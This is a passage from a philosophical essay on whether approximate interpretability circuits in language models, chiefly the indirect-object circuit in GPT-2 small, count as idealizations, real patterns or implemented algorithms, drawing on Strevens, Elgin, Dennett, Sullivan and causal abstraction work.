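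Whether the circuit passes depends on what it should explain. If it should explain only why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", then holding the other 118 heads at their averages is legitimate as long as doing so never reverses that preference. The circuit's average score of 3.10 suggests that reversals are rare, though an average can't rule them out. If the circuit should also explain the size of the preference, the omitted heads clearly make a difference. In both cases, the circuit also leaves out the later MLPs, which the model needs for the task. On Strevens's account, the circuit is therefore partly true, because it identifies some of the things that make a difference and omits others.

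Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), compares models to samples. A paint card shows a customer a colour by having that colour, and it doesn't matter that the card is small, flat and made of paper. Similarly, a model that is false as a whole can still "exemplify" a feature, meaning that it has the feature and draws attention to it. The model helps us understand its target if the target shares that feature. It may seem puzzling that an ideal gas can share anything with a real one, since ideal gases don't exist. Circuits don't raise this puzzle, because anyone can build and measure a network with most of its heads held constant.

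The indirect-object circuit does well by this standard. When it runs on its own, its heads mark the repeated name and steer attention away from it, and evidence from patching suggests that the same heads do so in the full network. On Elgin's account, we could call the circuit true enough for this purpose even though its scores are wrong. In the terms used so far, it is again partly true, but only about the feature it shares with the network. The account is weak, at least for circuits, because it sets no minimum for how important the shared feature must be, so a circuit could exemplify a genuine process that contributes very little to the behaviour.

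Potochnik allows more distortion than Strevens does. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), she argues that scientists seek causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another, and that these patterns may have exceptions. An idealization can help reveal a pattern even when it distorts something that matters. In one of her examples, biologists explain how vampire bats could evolve to share blood with bats that have failed to feed. They model the sharing as a repeated two-player game in which favours are returned, and they assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but the modeller sets them aside because their effects would obscure the long-term benefit of returning favours.

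On this account, the circuit can be true of a causal pattern even though the omitted heads matter. For example, in Wang's sentences, changing the signal about which name is repeated changes the name that the model favours. When the model does better or worse than the circuit predicts, it deviates from this pattern, and Potochnik expects such deviations. The account is also compatible with realism about patterns, because a researcher's interests determine which pattern to look for but not whether the network exhibits it.

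Potochnik also holds that idealizations are largely "unchecked", because scientists make little effort to eliminate them or control their influence. Luo and Chua reply that she has in mind a very demanding check, one that would show that everything left out is unimportant, and that weaker checks are still needed even if we reject that one. This reply seems especially strong for circuits, because checks on a network are easy to run and without them nobody knows how far the pattern extends.

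On all three accounts, a circuit would be merely useful if it matched the network's scores but its heads did not perform the functions they are labeled with.

### Idealization or deception

In 2022, the philosopher Will Fleisher used these ideas to defend explanations of machine-learning models against critics such as Rudin, pointing out that idealized models in science are wrong in places too. His main example was LIME, a tool that explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour on similar inputs. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for instance, LIME might report that high debt counted most. The formula works nothing like the network. But as Sullivan summarizes the argument, Fleisher thinks it does what a minimalist idealization should, because it simplifies, separates what made a difference from what didn't, and isolates a specific causal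 pattern.

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but thinks Fleisher shows only that such tools aim at minimalist idealization, not that they achieve it. Some simplifications in science fail. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The 5-kilometre limit made the calculation easier but put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and it was later dropped.

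Sullivan proposes to distinguish successful idealizations from deceptive ones by examining their purpose, their kind, the rule for testing them, and how they are presented to their users. She considers three possible rules for minimalist idealizations. Let b be the original model and e the explanation.

- *Map*: for every input x, b(x) = e(x). The explanation and the model always give the same output.
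- *Elimination*: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of input features and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing them leaves the model's decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: the chosen rule holds with a probability above some threshold t.

LIME and similar tools follow these rules poorly. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. Other researchers constructed explanations that hid the feature that mattered most. Sullivan concludes that these tools probably also distort things that make a difference.

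She did not apply the rules to circuits, but it is easy to try. The indirect-object circuit is meant to help researchers understand how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and the claim that 26 heads are enough for this makes the circuit look like a minimalist idealization.

The circuit fails on *map* if the output is a score, because its scores differ from the model's on many sentences. The three-step procedure, which outputs only a name, agrees with the model often enough on the original sentences to pass the *prob* version of the rule at a threshold of 99%. It would do worse on a test that included many sentences with both names repeated.

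*Elimination* concerns features of the input. The three-step procedure treats the place and the object as irrelevant, and Wang and colleagues varied both at random without disrupting the result. The rule can also be applied to components, but it is then much harder to satisfy. The circuit omits 118 heads as irrelevant. The 87% figure comes from removing all of them together, which tests only one of their 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) subsets. Suppose one omitted head raises the score by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. A good result for the whole set therefore doesn't show that each head is irrelevant.

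Sullivan observes that the ideal gas law works well partly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. By that standard, the same circuit can be a fair idealization in a research paper but a misleading one in a summary that leaves out the error. Wang and colleagues report the shortfall and describe the tests their circuit failed, so a careful reader of their paper knows the account is incomplete. Someone who has read only that a circuit is the mechanism a model uses would not know this.

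### How much detail is enough

Carl Craver, a leading philosopher of mechanistic explanation, denies believing that adding detail always improves an explanation, according to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Critics attributed this belief to mechanists, the philosophers who study mechanistic explanation. It would make every circuit a poor substitute for the full list of weights. Boone and Piccinini go further in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation typically involves many kinds of abstraction.

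Craver and David Kaplan set out the standard more exactly in 2020, arguing that an explanation should contain all the relevant details and that irrelevant ones don't improve it. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, such as why the model favours "Mary" rather than "John". Wang's score measures this preference. A component that raised the logits of both names equally would be irrelevant to it, even if it helped to explain why the model produces a name at all. Because that is a separate question, the circuit can omit the component and still be complete.

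This standard supports Wang and colleagues' choice of the circuit with the larger shortfall. The negative name movers affect the contrast between the two names, so they belong in the explanation even though including them makes the overall score less accurate. But the later MLPs also appear to be relevant, as do at least some of the 118 omitted heads, since holding them all at their averages lowers the score. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, the circuit is therefore a partial explanation that researchers could improve by adding to it, which is a milder verdict than calling it false.

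In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply this tradition to neural networks. They argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, by dividing the system's work into functions, finding the parts that perform them, and rebuilding the mechanism from what they have learned. They regard the handmade curve detectors of Olah and colleagues as a severe test, one that the proposed explanation would probably have failed if it were false. The handmade detectors also make a good case for minimalist idealization, because they worked much like the originals without many of the smaller weights. This suggests that those weights made little difference to how the originals respond to curves.

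Kästner and Crook, citing Craver and Kaplan, claim that an explanation need not go all the way down to individual parameters. They decline to say in general how much mechanistic detail is enough, because people want explanations for many purposes. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly holds that practical considerations and people's interests determine the lowest level of a mechanistic description.

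Someone who accepts this can still treat relevance as a matter of fact once the contrast and the level are fixed. But relevance comes in degrees. Some heads in the indirect-object circuit changed the score by only about 1% in the test used to select them. If an effect of that size is enough, many of the omitted heads may also qualify, and if any effect is enough, the complete explanation could be nearly the whole network. Researchers need a cutoff to keep the circuit small, and the requirement to include all relevant detail doesn't provide one.

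## The view that a circuit is a real pattern

It would be easier to decide which details to include in a circuit if one unit could measure both the complexity a detail adds and the accuracy lost without it. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) suggests the bit. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, was asking whether beliefs exist. Beliefs are very useful for predicting what people do, but they may not correspond to anything in particular in the brain. He wanted a position between treating beliefs as things in the head and treating them as fictions, and he first worked it out for a much simpler case.

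### Stripes with noise

Dennett used one program to print six small pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars with gaps between them. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also gave the wrong colour to a random 1% of dots in the cleanest frame, 10%, 25% or 33% in others, and 50% in the last. In that last frame the bars have disappeared, because a dot that is as likely to be wrong as right carries no information about the pattern.

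To decide whether bar code is really there in the noisy frames, Dennett imagines sending a frame to someone else. The sender can always transmit the "bit map", which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the rule for the stripes, followed by a list of exceptions. On Dennett's account, the data contain a pattern if they can be described in fewer bits than the bit map takes, even if nobody has found the shorter description yet. For a rule with exceptions, this means:

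length of the pattern + length of the corrections < length of the raw data

Dennett doesn't calculate the lengths, but it is easy to do. The simplest list of corrections gives the position of each wrong dot. This takes 10 bits per dot, since there are 900 positions and 10 bits can number 1,024. At 1% noise, about nine dots are wrong and the list takes 90 bits. At 10% it takes 900 bits, which saves nothing over using one bit for every dot. A better code uses fewer bits for common events than for rare ones. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for each wrong dot and log₂(1/(1 − p)) for each right one. At 10% noise, that is 3.32 bits for each of the 90 wrong dots and 0.152 bits for each of the 810 right ones, or about 422 bits in total.

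| Noise | Wrong dots | Corrections, listed by position | Corrections, ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 bits | 823 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

Someone who uses only the stripe rule to describe a frame with 25% noise will get about 225 dots wrong. But the rule and its corrections together still take fewer than the bit map's 900 bits, provided that the rule takes fewer than 170, so the pattern is in the data even though the rule is lossy. At 50% noise, the corrections alone are as long as the bit map, and no pattern is left.

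The number of bits a rule saves is a matter of degree, and it is more informative than which side of the inequality the rule falls on. Suppose the stripe rule takes 50 bits. In a frame of 900 dots, it shortens the description only if the noise is below about 36%. In a frame ten times as large, that cutoff rises to about 46%, because the sender still has to state the rule only once. Writing the rule in a different language would move the cutoff again. Frames just on either side of the cutoff differ little, since the rule saves or adds only a few bits.

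Passing the test also doesn't show that a description is the best one available. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, works through the example of the string 0110111001101110, which takes 16 bits to send digit by digit. The rule "repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong. If each correction takes one bit (a simplification, since a real list would also have to give the positions), the total is 10 bits, so the rule captures a pattern. But the rule "repeat 01101110 twice" also takes 8 bits and needs no corrections. Similarly, a circuit could pass the test and still contain an error that a researcher could fix without lengthening the description.

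### What a circuit saves

To apply the inequality to a circuit, we must first specify which data the circuit is meant to compress. For 1,000 of Wang and colleagues' original sentences, recording only which of the two names GPT-2 small favours takes 1,000 bits without any rule. The three-step procedure about repeated names disagrees with the model on 0.7% of such sentences, so the corrections take about 60 bits. Even if writing down the procedure takes a few hundred more, the saving is large, so the procedure easily counts as a real pattern in the model's answers.

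The result changes for sentences in which both names occur twice. The strict procedure gives no answer for them, so it saves no bits. A rule that parses the sentence and outputs the recipient would disagree with the model in 23.4% of these cases, so correcting the rule's output to match the model's would take about 785 bits per 1,000 sentences. Given enough of these sentences, the parsing rule compresses the model's answers better than the three-step procedure does. Yet the model's mistakes on them suggest that it detects repeated names rather than parsing the sentence. So a rule that compresses a network's outputs well can still misdescribe how the network produces them.

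The circuit's faithfulness of 87% can't go into the inequality, because it is a ratio of average scores, and the length of the corrections depends on how the errors vary. If the circuit fell short of the full model by exactly 0.46 on every sentence, a single instruction to add 0.46 would correct every score. Errors that differ from sentence to sentence need longer corrections, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's errors differ a lot. As a rule of thumb, a description saves one bit per score each time it halves the spread left to explain. The circuit would save one bit per sentence if the model's scores had a standard deviation of 2 and the circuit's errors a standard deviation of 1, but nothing if the errors varied as much as the scores. Two circuits could therefore both have a faithfulness of 87% when only one of them is a real pattern in the scores.

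The total also includes the length of the circuit's description. Specifying which 26 of the 144 heads belong to the circuit takes about 95 bits, and assigning each head to one of the seven groups takes another 73. But a list of heads isn't enough to calculate a score. To get the 87%, Wang and colleagues had to run those heads with their trained weights. Each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, so the 26 heads have about 5.1 million, and the circuit also relies on the model's MLPs. A description that includes all these weights would be too long to compress the record of even a million sentences.

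A defender can reply that researchers already have the weights, so the weights don't need to be sent. But anyone who has the weights can calculate the network's outputs exactly without a circuit. If a circuit saves that person anything, it must be effort.

### Gliders

In Dennett's second example, a pattern saves effort. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, each cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If the count is two, the cell stays as it is. If it is three, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. This law has no exceptions, and anyone who applies it patiently can predict the grid perfectly.

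Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An "eater" destroys a glider that runs into it and then repairs itself. People who know these objects can predict how large arrangements will change without calculating every cell. They have to qualify their predictions with "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray cells can break a glider, whereas the underlying law has no exceptions.

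Enough gliders and eaters can be combined into a computer that could play chess. William Poundstone, a writer on the Game of Life, estimated that a self-reproducing machine with a general-purpose computer inside it would cover about 10^13 cells. Most people looking at such a grid would see nothing of interest. But someone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict its future by working out a good move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would sometimes fail, since the program might play badly or debris might damage the machine.

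Describing the grid in terms of gliders and chess moves saves calculation, but it doesn't save bits as the stripe rule does. The starting grid and Conway's law already determine everything that happens later, so together they describe the whole history exactly, in far fewer bits than a record of every step. Like Conway's law, the weights of GPT-2 small are exact, fully known and laborious to apply. A person who knows the three-step procedure can predict "Mary" in a second without multiplying any matrices. The runnable circuit saves much less calculation, because it still needs 26 heads and the MLPs.

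### Different patterns in the same data

Dennett thinks two people can rightly use different patterns for the same data. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple bar code pattern and accepts a high error rate, say 33%. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a far more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his rule is so easy to use that he can place more bets.

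Description length partly settles this dispute. For a 900-dot frame, Jones needs 823 bits of corrections and Brown needs 258. If Jones's rule takes 50 bits, Brown has the shorter total as long as his rule takes fewer than 615. But the total doesn't include the work of applying the rule or the damage a mistake would do. Dennett argues that these depend on who is betting, and that both patterns are in the data either way.

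Suppose Jones and Brown are instead interpreting a woman called Ella, and they attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Each makes some wrong predictions, on different occasions, and neither can find any order in his errors that would let him improve. They also disagree about which parts of her behaviour are pattern and which are noise. Dennett makes the stronger claim that there might then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

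Wang and colleagues' two circuits for the indirect-object task partly resemble the patterns of Jones and Brown. The simpler circuit, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers, comes closer to the model's average score than the one they endorsed. A researcher who only wants to predict average scores on ordinary sentences could reasonably use it, but someone who wants to know what happens after the regular name movers are ablated needs the backup heads. The stronger claim about Ella is harder to apply here, because an experiment can determine whether the backup heads take over the copying, and the answer is the same for every researcher. Two circuits for one behaviour can both be useful, but if they imply conflicting descriptions of a particular head, at least one of those descriptions is false.

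Dennett also argues that a pattern can be real without an orderly process behind it. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour exists in a purer form inside the head, with noise added afterwards. The six frames have that kind of origin, since the program printed perfect stripes and then added noise. But Dennett also made striped frames in nearly the opposite way. He scattered black dots more densely around five positions to make blurred bands, then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random and changed the dots in it to match the majority. Sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step specified where an edge should go. A careful observer could tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the second process often puts an edge one dot too far to the left or right. Dennett thinks it can be rational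 to ignore this difference and call both bar code.

In GPT-2 small, the three steps could likewise be a clean process that other parts of the network disturb, or a tidy result of many small effects, none of which is a step in a procedure. Dennett would call the pattern real in both cases. His view is therefore easy to defend for approximate circuits, but it doesn't answer someone who asks whether the network runs the procedure and wants to know which case holds.

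### Stricter tests

The basic inequality is easy to satisfy, because any finite set of data contains accidental regularities, and some of them will shorten its description by a few bits. Several philosophers who accept Dennett's general idea have therefore added conditions. Knowing that a circuit is 87% faithful does little to show whether it meets any of them.

James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), require a real pattern to be projectible and non-redundant. A projectible pattern holds for cases beyond those from which someone drew it. They measure efficiency partly by logical depth, which is roughly the time a very short program needs to generate the data, so a pattern can be non-redundant because it saves calculation. The 87% doesn't show that the circuit is projectible beyond Wang and colleagues' templates, because they measured it on sentences from those templates.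 Within the templates, the circuit does hold for new combinations of names, places and objects. It already has trouble with sentences that repeat both names, and a proper assessment needs further tests on new inputs.

A pattern is non-redundant only if it gives us information that we could not get from the other patterns we already accept. On ordinary sentences, the indirect-object circuit adds little, because the statement "the model names the recipient" predicts the answer just as well without mentioning any heads. The circuit is non-redundant because it also predicts the effects of interventions. It predicts that the model's preference will reverse when an experimenter swaps the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which it did, whereas the simpler statement gives no prediction for that case.

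Suñé and Martínez (2021) make this kind of test more precise with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other data as input. They want to exclude patterns that can be ignored without losing information about the data. For example, "the top row is striped" is true of a striped frame and saves bits, but it is redundant if the program already has the rule for the whole frame.

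Applied to circuits, this idea has the odd consequence that a working part of a network can be dispensable. In the imaginary network with two identical circuits, either can do the task alone. If the data are just the network's ordinary answers, someone who has one circuit gains nothing from the other, so neither is indispensable. If the data also include the network's answers under ablation, both circuits become indispensable, because nobody could otherwise explain why removing one has no effect. It therefore matters a great deal that researchers include intervention results in the data. The measure that gave 87% doesn't help, since either circuit alone would score 100% on it.

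In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse focuses less on the data than on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. He argues that if the system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. This condition is needed because, with a sufficiently complicated translation scheme, one can find almost any pattern in almost any system. For example, one could "read" a chess game in the positions of raindrops by using a long enough table that assigned a move to each arrangement, but the game would come from the table.

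One part of the indirect-object circuit does very well on this test. Wang and colleagues translated what the S-inhibition heads transmit into an effect on the score using only a weighted sum, which has two numbers in it and closely matched the measured scores. A translation that required a second network with millions of weights would have been much less impressive, since that network might have been solving the task by itself. For the other groups of heads, the translation consists mostly of verbal labels, which are short but too imprecise for a program to compute anything from.

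In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), the philosopher of physics David Wallace holds that a pattern is real if the theories that mention it are useful, above all for explaining things and predicting reliably. On this view, tigers are real because zoology uses them to explain a great deal, and it would do so even if its predictions were often only roughly right. So an error of 13% doesn't by itself show that a circuit isn't real. But a circuit for one sentence type in one small model isn't much of a theory. By Wallace's standard, the best case that it is real rests on the kinds of part it includes. Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads when Wang and colleagues found some in the indirect-object circuit, so that concept helps to explain more than one behaviour. The concept of an "S-inhibition head" would also need to help explain other behaviours.

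### The argument over grammar

In 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate about real patterns in language models. The main article, Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argues that language models don't make linguistic theory obsolete. Part of the case is that grammatical structure is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, both in people and in language models.

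Futrell and Mahowald's main example is agreement between subject and verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. In the GPT-2 results they present, the model favoured the right verb in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular one. Humans get about 85% right on this task. Futrell and Mahowald expect that the processes behind such behaviour are messy and correspond only loosely to a concept like "grammatical subject", but they don't think this counts against the concept. They borrow a thought experiment from Dennett about aliens who can predict people's movements perfectly from atomic physics but have never heard of beliefs or desires. The aliens can predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they miss that the person wants coffee. Similarly, a list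 of everything that happens in a network would leave out the fact that the verb agrees with its subject.

In this picture, weights and activations are at the bottom, the grammar is at the top, and between them are circuits that "approximately compute" features such as whether a word is a singular subject. Futrell and Mahowald hold that the grammar would be real even if the mechanisms below it turned out to be irreducibly complex. They also say that researchers shouldn't stop at finding a compressible pattern in behaviour, because uncovering the mechanisms is a separate and very important task.

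The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman (co-author of *Every Thing Must Go*) wrote one of the commentaries published with Futrell and Mahowald's article. They are sympathetic but ask what the patterns are patterns in. Grammatical regularities could belong to the sentences that speakers and models produce or to the cognition that produces them, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

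Nefdt and Ladyman also think the comparison with Dennett's examples may be backwards. In the Game of Life, the bottom level is a simple, exact rule, and the complicated objects appear higher up. Futrell and Mahowald put the messy level at the bottom and the tidy rules of grammar above it. If language resembled the Game of Life, formal grammar would be the underlying law, and the untidy statistics of actual speech would emerge from it. Nefdt and Ladyman concede that grammar, unlike physics, does not always deliver predictions.

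Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Beliefs are a standard case of a real pattern, and whatever underlies them in the brain is certainly not simple. Probably nothing in the head corresponds consistently to each belief, since people believe things that they have never thought about, for example that the moon is not made of cheese. A pattern can therefore explain things without matching any single mechanism. As for circuits, they say that anyone who requires a circuit that computes a function exactly and without loss will not find one in a large network, and will not find one in a brain either. They suspect that researchers may have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithms a model uses. (They describe themselves as more sceptical on this point than another commentator, Raphaël Millière.)

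The reply seems right about grammar and about the demand for exactness, but it helps circuits less. A belief, as Futrell and Mahowald understand it, doesn't have to be located anywhere, and neither does a rule of agreement, whereas a circuit is a claim about what particular heads do. If those heads turned out to do something else, the three-step procedure could still be a real pattern in the model's answers, but the circuit would be wrong. Nefdt and Ladyman's question about where the pattern resides is therefore more pressing for circuits than for grammar. Another point in their commentary favours the circuit. A scientific model, they write, can represent what would happen under various conditions approximately and incompletely, without matching its target part for part. By that standard, a circuit may get many scores wrong and still be right about what happens when an experimenter changes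 one of its heads.

### Scoring explanations by length

Some interpretability researchers have begun to use description length as a measure of how good an explanation is. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat a network's behaviour as the data and an explanation as the rule. The total length is then

length of the behaviour = complexity of the explanation + cost of correcting it

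This is Dennett's sum again, with faithfulness in place of noise. A perfectly faithful explanation would need no corrections. Gauderis and colleagues recommend fixing a minimum level of faithfulness first and then looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than simply minimizing the total, as statisticians often do. Their reason is that statisticians have only noisy samples of the process they study, whereas interpretability researchers have the complete network and can measure exactly how far off an explanation is.

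Gauderis and colleagues require more than agreement on outputs, for the reason the parsing rule illustrates. They borrow a distinction from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own intermediate activations over a given range of inputs. Gauderis and colleagues then require an explanation to be detailed enough that someone could reconstruct from it what each component does. For every component f, the distance between what f computes and what it computes according to the explanation must be at most a tolerance ε. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any attention head but too vague for anyone to reconstruct the head from it.

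They claim that an explanation that meets the requirement for each component also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is correct if the tolerance ε is zero and the explanation covers every component. If ε is above zero, small errors in early components can add up or grow as later components process them, so a small ε for each component doesn't by itself guarantee a small error in the output.

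The indirect-object circuit would score poorly on this measure because it doesn't explain how the MLPs work, and because no one could reconstruct a head from a label such as "name mover". The missing 13% would have little to do with the low score. The formula for the S-inhibition signal comes closest to what Gauderis and colleagues ask for, because it gives a numerical effect that one can compare with the measured one.

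Their measure makes some of the trade-offs explicit but leaves the main choices to its user: how to measure distance, on which inputs, and how large ε may be. Gauderis and colleagues accept this and call faithfulness relative rather than absolute. They also note that an explanation's complexity depends on what the reader already knows. A specialist may need only one sentence about attention heads, but a reader who needs the terms explained requires a much longer explanation. The measure therefore doesn't determine where to set a threshold such as Punzo and colleagues' 85%.

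## The view that a circuit is the algorithm if it survives intervention

A rule of grammar can be a real pattern in a model's answers even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it. The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks researchers can often show more than such a pattern. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, he argues that language models implement specific algorithms for linguistic tasks and that experiments can reveal which ones. He agrees that grammatical structure is a real pattern, but the notion of a real pattern is deliberately liberal, so many stable statistical regularities also qualify. Algorithms are a special class of real patterns. An algorithm specifies a sequence of steps, and a system implements it only if those steps correspond to internal states that help cause the system's output.

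For "The keys to the cabinet", the rule of agreement predicts "are" but doesn't specify how the model arrives at it. One possible algorithm is to find the subject, store whether it is singular or plural, and choose a verb to match. If the model works this way, some internal state holds the number of the subject. Replacing that state with its value from "The key to the cabinet" should make the model prefer "is", even though the subject in its input is still plural.

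Millière also distinguishes algorithms from circuits. A circuit belongs to a particular network, and he calls a partial description of how its components interact a "mechanism sketch". An algorithm is abstract, so many different systems can carry it out. Strictly speaking, then, the question is whether the indirect-object circuit implements an algorithm, namely the three steps about repeated names, and not whether it is one.

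In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald agree that the most promising methods intervene on causes, but they expect less tidy answers than Millière does. They think researchers are unlikely ever to find something that is clearly a classical linguistic algorithm, because networks spread information over many components. They expect more modest findings, for example that an intervention on one part of a network reveals structure shared by related constructions. They also warn that an overly powerful method can find structure that isn't there.

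Their suggestion that we may have to accept shades of grey could mean either that a network follows one algorithm imperfectly or that there is no fact about which of several algorithms it follows. The formal version of Millière's test works well when an algorithm fits imperfectly, but less well when too many algorithms fit.

### Swapping one step

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that one group of neurons holds S. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. She also runs it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9 and the answer is 15. Then she runs the base input again, but overwrites the group of neurons with the values they had in the source run. If she is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12, rather than 6 or 15.

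This is an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, but the researcher has an algorithm that predicts the result of every swap.

An output of 12 rules out some rival hypotheses. If the neurons held the complete answer, the network would output 15, and if it didn't use them, it would still output 6. But 12 doesn't show that the neurons hold a + b, because if they held b + c, the network would add 1 to the source's 11 and also get 12. A different source input, such as (4, 5, 10), would separate these two hypotheses.

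| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A researcher has to try many pairs of inputs, chosen so that rival hypotheses predict different results. If 920 of 1,000 swaps give the output that the algorithm predicts, the interchange intervention accuracy is 0.92.

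Wang and colleagues performed this kind of swap on the S-inhibition heads, and on average it changed the model's preferred name as the three-step procedure predicts. A defender of the circuit can therefore judge it by how often swaps turn out as predicted rather than by its faithfulness figure of 87%.

### What has to match

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a definition. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides some of these rules, in the simplest case by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

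Comparing the two models requires two translations. The first, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(outcome of the network after i) = outcome of the algorithm after ω(i)

In the addition example, τ maps the activity of the neurons to a value of S, and ω maps "overwrite these neurons with their values from the source run" to "set S to 9". Overwriting the neurons, running the network and translating the result has to give the same answer, 12, as setting S to 9 and running the algorithm.

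Such a description leaves out neurons that match no variable, and many patterns of activity can count as the same value of S. But it contains nothing false about the network, so it is an abstraction rather than an idealization.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate result requires a base input and a source input, which gives 81², or 6,561, combinations. Swapping both results from separate sources gives 81³, or 531,441. They set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out the algorithm, and published code that verifies the match.

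In an earlier experiment with a trained network, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched the intermediate results. They found a match after rotating the coordinates, which means reading certain weighted sums of neurons instead of the neurons themselves. A rotation loses no information and leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore allow such a change of coordinates. They define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the system after some permitted translation. They leave open which translations to permit, and the triviality objection below depends on this choice.

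### When some of the swaps fail

A single failed swap rules out an exact abstraction, so a network with an accuracy of 0.92 does not strictly implement the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues want a graded notion of abstraction for practical use. This requires choosing how to measure the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the distances into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each outcome as right or wrong and averages the scores. According to Geiger and colleagues, the logit difference that Wang and colleagues used also fits this scheme.

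One example from Geiger and colleagues compares a model that adds whole numbers with a simpler one that adds only multiples of ten. We can translate between them by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. The first model adds 17 and 25 to get 42, which rounds down to 40, while the second adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The second model's answer is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and otherwise it is right. They give the average error as 4.5, but the worst error is 10, and the two models agree exactly in only 55% of cases.

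Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed a version of approximate abstraction that measures error by the worst case, which sets a limit on the error, as the rules for floating-point addition do. This is better than an average where a single failure could be serious, but it is much harder to establish. It is possible to check every swap in a network with 81 inputs, but not in a language model that accepts any sentence. Geiger and colleagues don't prescribe one measure for every purpose. They suggest that an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input for safety, while perfect faithfulness matters less on others.

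If the researcher drew the pairs of inputs at random from some range, a result of 0.92 means that about 92% of further swaps from that range should work, give or take about two percentage points. She can't conclude anything from it about inputs outside the range.

She also doesn't know how large the errors are. If each of the 80 wrong outputs is off by 1, the average error over all 1,000 swaps is 0.08. If ten of them are off by 100 and the other 70 by 1, the average error is 1.07 and the worst is 100. The accuracy is 0.92 in both cases.

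She also needs to know what score to expect from neurons that play no part in the calculation. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, such neurons would score about 0.07, because a + b is the same for the base and the source about 7% of the time, and the swap should then change nothing. On a task with only two possible answers, they might score 0.5, which would make 0.92 less impressive.

What the failures have in common also matters. Suppose the network works perfectly except that it stores 12 whenever a + b is 11. Eight of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 11, so random swaps would succeed 92% of the time on average. An amended algorithm would fit perfectly if it added a and b, changed the result to 12 if it was 11, and then added c. This leaves open whether the network runs the original algorithm or the amended one.

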